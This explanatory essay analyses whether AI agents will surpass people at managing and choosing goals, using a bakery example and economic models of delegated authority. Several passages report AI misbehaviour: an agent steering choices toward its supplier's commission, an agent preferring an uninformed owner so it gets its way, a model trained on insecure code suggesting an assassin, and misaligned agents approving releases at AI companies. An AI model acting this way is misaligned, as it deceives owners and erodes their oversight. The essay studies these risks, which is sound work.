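# Whether AI will outperform people at managing others and choosing goals, and what that means for human direction of AI agents

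## What does it mean to direct an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. If someone wants to claim travel expenses, a chatbot can explain how, while an agent can open the receipts, fill in the form and submit it. People who use agents this way do fewer tasks themselves and spend more time deciding what the agents should do and checking their work. Many companies and commentators expect people to keep managing the machines that do the tasks. Others think AI may become better than people at managing too, and at choosing which goals to pursue. People would then lose most of their say over what happens from day to day, even if everything the agents did still served some human wish.

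### From answering questions to doing whole jobs

Definitions of "agent" vary. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools when needed, and adapt as circumstances change. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a set of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, rather than looking for a single definition. The capacities are representing its surroundings, having goals, estimating how well possible actions would serve them, choosing between actions, planning a sequence of them, learning from the results, and doing all this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when the floor is dusty has several of these capacities to a small degree. A coding agent that reads a program, plans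 a change, tests it and tries again has considerably more agency.

On Chai and Railton's account, the person sets an end goal and some constraints, and the system works out the means, including any smaller goals along the way. Their example is the driverless taxi, which would be useless to the public if passengers had to specify every action on the route. The passenger names a destination and the car does the rest, including making some decisions too fast to consult anyone.

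*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) calls this transfer of authority to carry out a task "delegation." People have delegated to software for decades, but earlier systems had a fixed set of actions and a workflow defined in advance. Agents interpret vague instructions in ordinary language and decide whatever the instructions leave open, so a person who types one sentence may delegate dozens of decisions without listing them.

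The jobs people give agents range from large projects to small chores. Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, asked the coding agent Claude Code to update an entire paper on voting by mail that he had published five years earlier, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes its reporter's agents, which file expense reports, sort email, book haircuts and report parcels stolen from the lobby.

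*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. OpenAI employs or pays all the researchers, which gave them access to the data and perhaps a reason to view the findings favourably. They used an AI model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of the individual Codex users in their sample sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more of human work. By May 2026, 25.6% did. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises readers to treat these estimates as evidence of a trend, not as exact figures. The first message of a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work, so people tend to hand over the broad job and then correct it, much as they would with a colleague.

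Only a minority of users still worked this way in June 2026. Fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3% of those with accounts through an organisation. The distinction between chatting and delegating is also unclear, since ChatGPT used an outside tool in about a fifth of its turns and Codex in about three-fifths.

### What a manager does

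Lee, who runs the AI company 01.AI and used to run Google's business in China, explains in *AI agents need middle managers too* that middle managers exist because no executive can read every document or speak to every employee. A manager sets priorities, divides and assigns the work, motivates the people doing it, monitors their progress, judges the results, and hires and dismisses staff. Managing people usually combines these tasks in one job. Some of them stay almost the same when managing AI agents, and others nearly disappear.

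Setting priorities carries over from managing people to directing agents. In *What do managers even do now?*, Cate (2026) describes watching an engineer with no staff realise they had become a manager by running several agents at once, giving them direction and deciding what was worth doing. Cate advises people in this position to look past the bug in front of them to the whole class of bug, and past today's problem to the next one.

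Directing AI agents also involves dividing and assigning work. Sinda Khenine, an engineer at Electrolux whose work features in Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots*, gives agents their context and rules, checks what they produce and combines the output of several into one product. Khenine also picks the models, which is the closest equivalent here to hiring. Dismissing a model means switching to a different one.

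A person directing an AI agent mostly doesn't have to motivate it, since an agent needs neither a raise nor a reason to care about the product. *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?* (Clark, 2026) quotes Kit Krugman, who heads human resources at the software firm Altana, as saying that people are "much more highly volatile than agents, at least so far". Clark had assumed that managing software would be easy compared with managing people, but gave up the idea after talking to people who do it.

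Agents are hard to monitor because they work very fast, never rest, and often deliver faulty work without giving an error message. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, add that agents may fail to follow instructions, or waste time and money on tasks that older, simpler systems could have done as well. People can also miss errors when they check the results. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, cite research by Emma Wiles of Boston University in which people caught 18% fewer errors when they believed the work came from an "AI employee" than when they believed it came from a chatbot.

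It seems fair to call directing AI agents "managing" if it takes largely the same skill as managing people. The economist David Deming and colleagues found that people who lead human teams well tend to be good at coordinating AI agents too. Fortune (2025) reported that similar habits help with both: asking questions when something is unclear, spelling out what is expected, and learning by trial and error. Microsoft's description of an employee who gives agents regular feedback and even performance reviews is weaker evidence, since this may be partly for show.

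### A bakery and four levels of choice

Management needs a purpose, and some purposes serve others. A bakery owner, for example, might want a secure income and a shop that the neighbourhood likes. These are *final goals*, which a person wants for their own sake.

The owner of a bakery has to decide whether to open a second branch. This is an *agenda choice*, a decision about which projects or problems to take up, and in what order. The branch competes with other uses of the owner's money and time, such as supplying cafés or replacing the ovens. If the branch goes ahead, the owner sets it a sales target, which is a *subgoal*, something a person pursues because it serves a further goal. Someone then has to decide who bakes on Tuesday and who serves at the counter, which is an *assignment*.

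A final goal differs from a subgoal in that the owner would still want it if it served no other purpose. If the second branch could reach its sales target only by selling bread at a loss, the owner would drop the target without regret. But if the owner could earn the same income from a shop that the whole street disliked, something would still be missing. A well-liked shop also brings in customers, and the owner may value it partly for that reason, but being liked remains a final goal as long as the owner would want it without the extra trade. The second branch also serves a further goal, so it is strictly a subgoal. It gets a separate name because the owner had to choose it over rival projects, which takes a different skill from setting a sensible target for one of them.

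*Day-to-day direction* means regularly choosing subgoals, priorities and assignments. In the bakery, it includes setting the rota, the sales target and the agenda. It also includes opening a branch, which is rare but is a larger decision of the same kind as the owner's weekly choice of which problem to address first. It doesn't include choosing final goals, which the owner might set once and not revisit for twenty years.

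The owner can give these levels away one at a time. An agent that draws up the rota has taken over assignment. An agent told to run the branch and meet a sales target also chooses the subgoals, such as how much flour to order and what to charge for rye. If the owner asks an agent whether to open the branch at all, and always follows the answer, the agent also sets the agenda, even though the owner still signs the lease. Economists would say that the owner keeps formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but has lost real authority, the effective control over the decision. In the most extreme case, the owner tells the agent only that the aim is a secure income and a well-liked shop. The agent's work would still serve the owner's wishes, but the owner would not direct any of it from day to day.

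Companies are already working out how much to delegate to agents. Ferrazzi and Smith found that people tend to treat an agent as a tool, an intern, a service provider, a teammate or an expert. A tool does a narrow task on command, and people closely check an intern's work. A service provider receives an outcome, a standard and some limits, and chooses its own methods. A teammate helps to develop the ideas. An expert may know more than the person asking, and the danger is that the person stops questioning it. Ferrazzi and Smith insist that the human stays accountable in all five cases. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone can be accountable for decisions without making them. A bakery owner who follows an expert agent's advice on everything chooses very little, but is still accountable to the bank for the loan.

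Most present use falls well short of that. People still specify most of the goals, Chai and Railton observe, and the agent's freedom extends to subgoals and plans. The "end goal" an agent receives is itself nearly always somebody's subgoal. The taxi passenger does not want to be at the station for its own sake. Hall wanted an up-to-date paper because he thought research should keep pace with events. He noticed that nobody updates such papers and picked one to start with, so he kept control of the agenda and delegated the work under it. Chai and Railton see nothing in the idea of agency that requires the boundary to be there, since agents in the natural world, including humans, revise their end goals as well as their plans.

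### The "agent boss"

Forecasters commonly expect this arrangement to spread to everyone. In a prominent example, Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) predicts that workers will become "agent bosses", who build agents, delegate to them and manage them. Every worker, from the boardroom to the front line, would have to think like the chief executive of a start-up staffed by agents, and even new recruits would be managers from their first day. Microsoft expects companies to make this change in three phases. First, AI helps people do their existing work faster. Agents then join teams and take on specific tasks at human direction. Finally, agents run entire business processes while people set the direction and check in as needed. In a supply chain, for instance, agents would handle logistics from end to end, while people would guide them, resolve exceptions and manage relations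 with suppliers.

Microsoft sells such agents, which helps explain its enthusiasm. The workers in its own survey were more cautious. When asked what could become part of their job or their team's within five years, 36% of leaders and 21% of employees picked managing agents. Events since then have mostly matched Microsoft's expectations. The number of active agents in its office software grew fifteenfold in the year to March 2026, according to Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026). Salesforce has replaced around 4,000 customer service roles with agents under human supervisors, according to ITPro's *Should workers prepare to become AI agent bosses?* Clark cites a McKinsey finding that 40% of companies with revenue of $1 billion or more now use agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier. Some human resources departments have begun to argue about managers' pay, which often depends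 on headcount, because it is unclear whether agents should be included in that count.

The forecast describes the present fairly well, but Microsoft offers much less support for its claim that the process ends with people on top, directing. The 2026 edition lists "what only humans can do", beginning with setting clear intent, which means defining the desired outcome and the standard of quality, and designing how people and AI share the work. But a "desired outcome" could be the bakery owner's secure income or the second branch's sales target. The wish for a secure income has to come from the owner, but it is much harder to see why the sales target does. Designing how the work gets done is largely dividing and assigning it, and the OECD already uses the term "agentic AI" for groups of agents that break down tasks and delegate them to one another.

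Lee is more hopeful about managers, and history offers some support. In 1958 two management scholars predicted that computers would eliminate middle management by the 1980s. Computers took over many of the tasks, but the managers stayed. Lee thinks managers will become more valuable as AI takes on more work, because building trust and guiding a team through uncertainty will remain human skills. That may be so, but the 1980s are a limited guide, because computers then could not run a meeting or negotiate with a supplier.

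*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk by OpenAI co-founder Schulman (2023), starts from the opposite expectation. If AI comes to outperform people at basically all jobs, there will be strong economic incentives to give it more power over decisions, even to let it run companies. Management is one of those jobs. Both people and machines can set priorities, assign work and judge results well or badly. If agents keep improving at the work that managers oversee, it is unclear why people would stay better at managing.

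## Why might better AI managers leave people little to direct?

If people do not stay better at managing, they could lose day-to-day direction in five steps:

1. AI becomes better than people at managing work: assigning it, monitoring it and judging the results.
2. AI becomes better than people at choosing subgoals and setting agendas.
3. People and organisations that defer to AI on these matters do better than those that don't.
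4. Deference therefore spreads until it is normal.
5. People keep their final goals but make few of the choices that serve them.

The fifth step is the conclusion, and it follows only if the other four hold. None of the steps requires an AI to disobey anyone. Schulman assumes that people will have managed the alignment problem (making AI do what people intend) and still finds the prospect unsettling. AI-run companies could operate much faster than human-run ones, because AIs think and decide faster, and slower companies lose customers. AI-run companies would also be easier to manage. Schulman thinks the same incentives might apply to militaries and governments, though probably unevenly. They would be weaker for a tax office, which has no rival, than for an army, which may lose a war if it is slow.

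In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Schulman hoped that people would still be "the drivers" of what AIs end up doing, because AI has no desires of its own unless someone puts them there. That could happen even if people no longer directed AIs day to day, just as a passenger in a driverless taxi is the reason for the trip but doesn't drive.

### What each step depends on

AI would outperform human managers if it did the whole job better for the money, even if the best human managers were still better at parts of it. An AI manager of ordinary ability could do this if it read every report, answered at any hour and cost so little that every employee could have one. The obstacle would be some part of management that AI does badly and that nobody can separate from the rest, such as earning a team's trust. Schneier and Sanders expect that the most effective leaders in the coming years may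 still be those who excel at the old principles of managing people, because these seem to apply directly to teams that mix people and agents. They may be right about the principles, but AI can learn them too, because people have been writing them down for a long time.

The second premise needs separate support, because an agent could be excellent at scheduling staff and still be wrong about whether to open a branch. AI can only be better at choices like that if they have better and worse answers, and often they do. Whether a second branch would make the bakery owner's income more secure depends on rents, customers and the price of flour, and the owner may well misjudge it. The AI also has to know the owner's final goals, including how much income the owner would give up to be better liked in the neighbourhood, which it can't learn from market research. So this premise is more plausible when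 the goal is simple, like profit, than when several goals conflict.

Even if AI chooses better than a person, someone who checks its decisions might catch enough mistakes to justify the delay. Deferring to the AI completely is better only if the delay would do more harm than the mistakes that checking would catch. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Schulman, thought it would, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that however much you speed up most of a process, the part you leave alone limits the speed of the whole.

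Suppose a company takes ten days to decide on a new product, nine for analysis and one for a manager's review. Skipping the review would save a tenth of the time, which is hardly worth the risk. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the decision takes 1.9 days, and skipping the review would save more than half of that. If AI makes the analysis a hundred times faster, the review takes up 92% of the time. The manager works as quickly and carefully as before, but the company has a much stronger reason to skip the review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the companies that build the most advanced AI, where each step they automate strengthens the reason to automate the next.

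This only works if speed matters, though. A bakery that considers a new branch once in ten years loses nothing by thinking it over for a day. Schulman also doubted that AI-run firms would be better in every way. They might do better most of the time but occasionally malfunction badly. If so, making people liable for the damage would give firms a reason to keep human oversight. That reason might come too late for some firms, because a firm with rare but terrible failures can look like the best in its industry for years.

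For people to have little left to direct, deference to AI would also have to spread. Patel argued that companies and countries that keep people in the loop will lose to those that don't. AISafety.info, an introductory site on the risks of AI, similarly argues that once planning software is much more competent than people, keeping them around to direct it makes it less efficient and less competitive. Schulman replied to Patel that if this happened, people would need regulation to stay in the loop, and either every country or every supplier of AI models would have to agree to it.

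Organisations might also defer to AI for reasons that have little to do with results. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper about the limits that AI suppliers build into their systems' advice, suggests that organisations will prefer to delegate the decisions they argue about most, such as how to trade safety against speed. An AI system that rules out some of the options replaces a political negotiation with a technical output, so people avoid the argument. The organisation may then get worse at settling such disputes itself, which makes it harder to stop relying on the AI. The paper offers this only as a plausible mechanism.

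Finally, people's goals have to leave most of the details open. A reader of the newsletter Roots of Progress compared the future of business to a 401(k), the American retirement account in which savers typically pick a broad type of investment and leave the rest to a fund. You would tell your agent to make you some income, and it would ask whether you wanted that income to be steady, secure or as large as possible. It would then do the work, perhaps through investments and start-ups too complicated for you to follow. You would get into specifics only if you cared about doing a particular thing. That exception could be large. For example, someone who wants to bake bread by hand every morning for its own sake will still make many decisions about how to do it.

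### Patel's automated firm

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel later described what a company might look like if AI did all the work and all the managing. He assumed AI that can do basically anything a person can, and considered what such workers would gain from being software.

AI managers could be copied to work in many places at once. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, oversees 200,000 employees through some 30,000 middle managers. Patel imagines replacing those managers with copies of an AI version of Pichai. The copies could plan every product, review every code change and handle every negotiation, all following one strategy. Patel thinks this would also end the problem of employees who pursue their own interests or can't tell what matters most.

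The copies could also pool what they learn. A human chief executive depends on filtered reports and a few important meetings, but Patel's central AI would send out specialised copies and absorb what each had learned from its customers and engineering problems. People can't pass on knowledge that way, so they spend years teaching one another.

Running such an AI would need only computing power, and Patel expects firms to use most of it at the top, where decisions are worth most. Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for its AI chief executive. The AI could, for example, simulate how American regulators would respond if Google bought eBay, or compare a thousand strategies before choosing one.

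A firm made of software could also copy itself whole, which human companies can't do because their culture and know-how depend on particular people. If automated firms multiply and take over one market after another, deference to AI could spread without anyone having to persuade human managers to hand anything over.

Patel is 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. The essay is most useful for explaining why AI might manage better without being cleverer than the people it replaces. It is less convincing about the quality of the decisions. Thirty thousand copies of one manager would share the same blind spots instead of making different mistakes, as different managers do. Simulating a thousand strategies helps only if the simulation resembles the market. Patel accepts part of this, and expects profits and losses to keep correcting firms whose internal plans drift from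 reality. Patel also admits that shareholders would know roughly nothing compared with the AI in charge, so even the firm's owners would be poorly placed to direct it.

### How a bakery owner might stop deciding

A small business could reach much the same point without anyone planning it. At first, a bakery owner asks an AI agent for advice. It suggests baking less rye on Mondays and raising the price of croissants. The owner takes some of the advice and rejects the rest, then compares the results after a few months and finds that most of the rejected suggestions were good.

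The owner then lets the agent draw up the rota, the flour order and the prices, and approves them each evening. Checking them takes half an hour in the first week but only a minute by the third month, because the owner has stopped finding anything to change. Nothing happens without the owner's approval, but the owner no longer looks at the sales figures closely enough to know when to refuse.

A rival opens across the street, and its agent changes prices every hour. An owner who approves their own agent's prices each evening can't keep up, so the owner stops reviewing them and asks the agent to report only emergencies, leaving it to decide what counts as one.

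Eventually the agent recommends a second branch and presents three possible sites, having already rejected forty others, along with the options of supplying cafés or replacing the ovens. The owner visits the three sites and picks one, which feels like the most important decision of the year. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) calls choosing which options the owner sees "agenda control", and treats it as one of three ways people lose influence to AI. The other two are removing people from decisions, as happened with the prices, and giving AI a share of the deciding power.

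Moon and Boudreaux base their model on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing on it. It is minimal if removing any one member would end this power. Suppose three siblings own the bakery and vote on everything. Any two of them can settle a matter, so each of the three pairs is a minimal decisive coalition. If two of the siblings always vote as the agent advises, the agent alone can settle everything, even though it has no vote. The third sibling has delegated nothing and still studies every question and votes independently, but no longer has any influence.

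This is an example of the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model, in which a single minimal coalition decides every question. A human dictator would also fit this definition, so Moon and Boudreaux also propose tracking who belongs to the decisive coalitions. Boudreaux explains in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that each choice to delegate may make perfect sense, even as thousands or millions of them add up to no human really deciding anything.

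If the bakery grows into a national chain, it may acquire a board of directors, and the law may require the directors to be people. They could meet every quarter, question the management and vote. But if AI runs the company, writes the board papers and drafts the directors' questions, the board may have little effect on how the company is run. The directors would keep their formal authority but have real authority only over the matters they still understood.

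Throughout all this, the owner's income is secure and the neighbourhood likes the shop. The agent has done everything the owner wanted.

### How this differs from a takeover or losing a job

The bakery owner gives power away willingly, a little at a time, to a system that does as it is told, whereas in an AI takeover, AI systems gain power against people's wishes. Giving power away willingly can still lead to a takeover. Pistillo and colleagues describe AI companies delegating first the work, then the review of the work, and finally the decisions about what to research and release, although people still make most of those decisions today. They fear that a company will unknowingly hand the decisions to a misaligned agent, one with goals its developers did not intend, which could then approve the release of other misaligned systems. Deference makes such a disaster easier, but people could lose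 day-to-day direction even without one.

Some people would welcome handing control to AIs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander distinguishes "successionism", in which AIs replace people or disregard their interests, from "handoverism", the view that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve human interests well. Handoverism is a recommendation and the argument in five steps is a prediction, so one can accept either and reject the other. Handover can also go further than the argument predicts. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects to a future in which people live comfortably in a civilisation "whose direction is no longer ours to decide". An AI that sets the direction of a whole civilisation is probably also choosing some of the final goals, which the bakery owner's agent never does.

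Losing the power to direct is also different from losing a job. A shop manager who reads out an AI agent's rota every morning still has a job, but directs nothing. The shop's owner might never have worked there, but could still lose control of the agenda. Someone who loses a job to AI, meanwhile, might spend the free time restoring an old boat with the help of several agents, and make every decision about it.

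### Where critics attack the argument

Some critics deny that AI will manage better than people because, like Lee, they expect building trust to remain a human skill. But that skill does little to protect the role of someone who manages only agents.

Others accept that AI will run projects well but doubt that it will choose them well. People may know things about their own wishes that no agent can find out. Long-range strategy may also depend so much on luck and slow feedback that extra intelligence adds little. A software engineer who had been through three start-ups argued in the comments on Roots of Progress that insights about markets and sales lose value as more people learn them. If an AI gives every bakery the same excellent advice, none of them gains an advantage over the others. This is a good objection to advice that everyone can buy, but it applies less to an agent that learns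 from a single firm's private data.

Rare but serious failures could also make deferring to AI a bad choice, and even if it were a good one, laws, liability or habit could keep people in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the claim that people could lose influence bit by bit, asks why society couldn't deal with such problems as they emerge. It rates them as about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. *Being Against Handoverism* is much more pessimistic about the alternatives to handing control to AI. It reports that Jan Leike of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI both reject such a handover, but it finds no stable way to avoid one except not building superintelligent AI.

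The remaining critics accept the whole argument and don't mind the outcome it predicts. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might increase their effective control over what happens to them. The bakery owner wanted a secure income and a well-liked shop, and might never have achieved either alone.

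## Can an owner who knows less than the agent still decide anything?

The agent rejected forty sites for the bakery's second branch and left the owner three to choose from. The owner could have rejected those too, but had no good reason to. Economists studied this situation long before AI agents existed, because directors, ministers and business owners already had the final say on matters their staff understood better. Their models help explain when it makes sense to defer to a better-informed agent, and what can go wrong.

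### Why people with the right to refuse keep agreeing

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, asked why people with formal authority over a decision often lack real authority over it. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their board, which top executives may dominate. Those executives, in turn, often approve whatever their divisions propose.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an owner and an agent can carry out one project or none. The projects all look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them, and at least one is so bad that picking at random would be worse than doing nothing. An owner who has studied them picks the best one, whatever the agent thinks. If only the agent has studied them, it proposes its own favourite. The owner might have preferred a different project, but approves this one because it is still better than doing nothing. The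 agent then has real authority, even though the owner could have refused.

### The owner who stops looking

The owner's results depend on E, the probability that the owner finds out what the projects are worth; e, the probability that the agent does; and α, a measure of how well the agent's favourite project suits the owner. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that they both prefer the same project, and otherwise the agent's favourite is worth nothing to the owner.

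Let the owner's best project be worth 1. The owner gets it with probability E. Otherwise, the owner has to rely on the agent, who has an answer with probability e, and that answer is worth α on average. Before subtracting the cost of finding out, the owner can expect

E + (1 − E)eα

Suppose the bakery owner starts with a junior assistant who wants nearly the same things (α = 0.95) but works out the answer half the time (e = 0.5). The owner studies the options carefully enough to know the answer 60% of the time. The expected payoff is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.79. The owner decides in 60% of cases and the assistant in 20%. In the remaining 20%, neither knows the answer, so nothing happens.

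An AI agent with the same α then replaces the assistant. It finds the answer 99% of the time, and the owner now knows the answer only 5% of the time. The owner's payoff rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, but the owner decides in only 5% of cases.

The owner stops studying the options because there is less to gain from it. An informed owner gets 1 and an uninformed owner gets eα, so being informed is worth 1 − eα. This was about 0.53 with the assistant but is only 0.06 with the AI agent. If the owner had kept studying as hard as before, the payoff would have been 0.98 instead of 0.94, which may not justify the evenings spent on the sales figures.

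How far the owner cuts back on staying informed depends on how much effort it takes. Suppose each extra percentage point of knowledge takes more effort than the last, and that the increase is constant. An owner who found it worthwhile to be informed 60% of the time with the assistant would then choose about 7% with the AI agent, even though no one has deceived the owner or taken any rights away.

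The owner could lose just as much control by having too many agents, even if the agents were no better. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss with several subordinates has to divide the same attention among them. With ten junior assistants instead of one, and the same costs, the owner would be informed about each one's projects only 6% of the time. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2017) similarly asked whether real authority might shift to machines if human judgement gets worse as people oversee more. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to find out how many AI agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

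Urgency has a similar effect. If a product will soon be obsolete, each day spent investigating it uses up a larger share of the profit. Aghion and Tirole found that the owner then investigates less, and that an owner who trusts the agent enough approves its proposal without checking it. This is roughly what happened with the bakery's hourly prices.

However, the owner has more reason to look into a decision when more is at stake. If opening a branch is worth ten times as much as an ordinary project but is no harder to understand, the same owner would want to be informed about it 68% of the time. The owner would then leave the flour order to the agent and still decide about the branch. But if the branch is also ten times as hard to understand, the figure falls back to 7%. So whether people keep making the big decisions depends partly on whether those decisions become too hard to understand.

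### What a less loyal agent costs

So far the agent's goals have almost matched the owner's. The table shows what happens when they differ more, still assuming that the agent finds an answer 99% of the time. The last column uses the same straight-line costs as before.

| α | Owner's payoff if informed 5% of the time | Gain from being informed | How often an owner who knew α would choose to be informed |
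|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 24% |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 58% |

If α is below about 0.79, an owner who is informed only 5% of the time would have been better off with the junior assistant, because the agent's skill doesn't make up for its different aims. But an owner who knows that α is low can limit the damage by looking more often.

Aghion and Tirole mostly assume that the agent's favourite project never harms the owner. Without that assumption, even an agent that nearly always agrees with the owner can be dangerous. Suppose it picks the owner's best project 95% of the time, but the other 5% of its choices each lose ten times what a good project earns. Its choices are then worth, on average, 0.45 times what a good project earns, and the owner should go back to being informed roughly 63% of the time. If each bad choice lost more than nineteen times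 what a good project earns, an uninformed owner would do better to reject everything. This supports Schulman's point that rare but serious failures could justify human oversight of AI-run firms.

### When a person should keep the final say

An organisation can sometimes do better by leaving the final decision to a person, even though an AI would choose better. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a boss who must give the final say to either an employee or an AI. The AI chooses what is best for the boss whenever it finds the answer. The employee chooses what they like best, but works harder to find it if the decision is theirs. If the AI has the final say, the employee's work rarely makes a difference, so they may put in less effort.

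Suppose the AI finds the boss's best project 80% of the time. The boss and the employee each value their own favourite project at 1. The boss values the employee's favourite at 0.9, but the employee values the boss's at only 0.2. With a simple version of the model's effort costs, the employee finds a project 84% of the time if they have the final say, and only 20% of the time if the AI has it. The boss's expected payoff is about 0.88 with the employee in charge and 0.84 with the AI in charge.

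If the employee worked as hard either way, the boss would get 0.95 by giving the AI the final say, so the case for human authority in this model depends entirely on motivation. In some versions, the boss prefers a less reliable AI, or one whose choices the employee dislikes, because this keeps the employee alert. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job.

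This only protects the employee's authority while the AI is fairly unreliable. If the AI finds the answer 90% of the time instead of 80%, the boss does slightly better by putting it in charge. More generally, the AI should have the final say whenever its chance of finding the answer is at least α, which measures how well the employee's favourite suits the boss. The employee's effort also has to be useful to the boss. If a second AI agent can do the research, the boss doesn't need to keep anyone motivated.

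### Do people move up or down?

Athey and colleagues assume there is a human boss. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) instead lets people's place in a firm depend on how much they know. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who solve the problems they can and pass the rest to more knowledgeable "solvers".

A solver's time limits the size of the team. If answering a question takes half as long as doing a job, and workers can solve 60% of problems themselves, one solver can support five workers. If the workers can solve 80%, the solver can support ten.

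Ide and Talamàs then add a large supply of AI agents that all know the same amount. If the AI knows about as much as a worker, it takes over routine work, and the most knowledgeable workers become solvers. This resembles Microsoft's forecast that everyone will become an "agent boss". But if the AI knows about as much as a solver, it takes over problem-solving, and the least knowledgeable solvers move into routine work.

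In this model, nobody who knows less than the AI remains a solver. If knowledge is spread evenly through the population, and answering a question again takes half as long as doing a job, about 24% of people are solvers before AI arrives. An AI that can solve 85% of problems leaves at most 15% of people in that role, and one that can solve 99% leaves at most 1%.

People who move down don't necessarily become poorer. With an AI as knowledgeable as a solver, the least knowledgeable workers earn more because they get better help. The most knowledgeable people also gain, since they can use AI agents for routine work. But this assumes that some people always know more than the AI. If the AI can solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people lose out. And if there are more AI agents than there is work for them to do, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

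Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice, perhaps because the law forbids it to work alone. Total output is lower, but the least knowledgeable people gain more. This restriction doesn't necessarily leave people in charge, because the AI's only job is then to tell workers how to solve the problems they can't solve themselves, which is the solver's job at the top of the firm.

The early evidence mostly fits the case in which people move up. In a 2022 survey of lawyers working on mergers and acquisitions, AI had taken over some document review, and junior lawyers were doing more complex work. Ide and Talamàs call this evidence anecdotal, and AI has improved enormously since. Their model also covers only part of a manager's job. It includes solvers who handle difficult problems, but not where the firm's opportunities come from, so it doesn't show who would set the agenda.

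### What changes when the agent is an AI

Aghion and Tirole were writing about human agents, who have little reason to study the options if their boss looks into everything and keeps overruling them. Firms can therefore gain from keeping bosses too busy to interfere. An AI agent works just as hard however often its owner checks, as Athey and colleagues' assumptions imply, so the owner has one less reason to limit the checks.

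The owner also has less reason to give up formal authority. Aghion and Tirole explain that firms hand over the right to decide either to encourage initiative or to make a job more attractive, and an AI agent needs neither. Keeping the right can only help, as long as it doesn't slow things down, but it matters only in the rare cases when the owner and the agent both know the answer and disagree. In the bakery example, where a good project is worth 1, the right is worth 0.015 with the junior assistant and 0.0025 with the AI agent. So people might well keep the right to overrule their AI agents and hardly ever use it.

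Employers usually deal with conflicting interests by offering bonuses or threatening penalties. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that these may have no effect on an AI agent, and that monitoring may fail if the agent works too fast or does something very surprising. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), the vocabulary of delegation carries over to AI, but not the assumption that the agent has its own interests, which incentives must bring into line.

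That doesn't mean an AI agent will do what its owner wants. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares an AI's training to a contract. A designer can't specify everything an AI should care about, just as a contract can't cover every eventuality, so people can't be sure what the AI is trying to achieve. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code. When a user later mentioned trouble with their spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin. An owner who had tested the original model on marital advice would have been badly wrong about α.

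An agent may also serve someone other than its owner. *Governing AI Agents* points out that private companies build the most advanced agents, and that users may not notice when an agent's choices benefit its supplier. For example, a bakery's agent might prefer a flour merchant that pays the agent's developer a commission. The owner would find this even harder to spot if the agent had passed the ordering to a second agent that the owner never chose.

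If an AI agent did care about getting its own way, it might prefer an uninformed owner. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent can get something it likes either through its own research, which may fail, or from an informed owner whose choice happens to suit it. An agent whose research succeeds 99% of the time would want the owner to know more only if the owner's choice were worth over 99% as much to it as its own.

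The model also assumes that becoming informed always takes the same effort, but an owner who stops keeping informed may find it harder to start again. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes expertise as something people build through study and practice and lose without them. If AI agents do all the routine work, beginners have nowhere to practise, so there will be fewer experts to check the agents later. Experts also help to replace themselves, because companies can use their corrections to train the next AI. An agent that learns from corrections may understand the owner's wishes better, which could be good for the owner but also makes keeping informed seem even less worthwhile.

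Taking back the power to decide can also be difficult. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that once AI has replaced a government's experts, the lost skills and the money already spent make it harder to revoke the delegation. Aghion and Tirole consider a milder version, in which the agent can act without permission and the owner can stop a project later, but at a loss. The owner should intervene only if letting the project continue would cause a greater loss. If the loss from doing without the agent grows every year, the owner will put up with worse and worse decisions before stepping in.

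### Can the owner tell that the agent has changed?

The most doubtful assumption is that the owner knows α. If α falls from 0.95 to 0.8 without the owner noticing, the owner will keep checking 5% of decisions and lose about 0.14 on each project. An owner who knew about the fall would check much more often.

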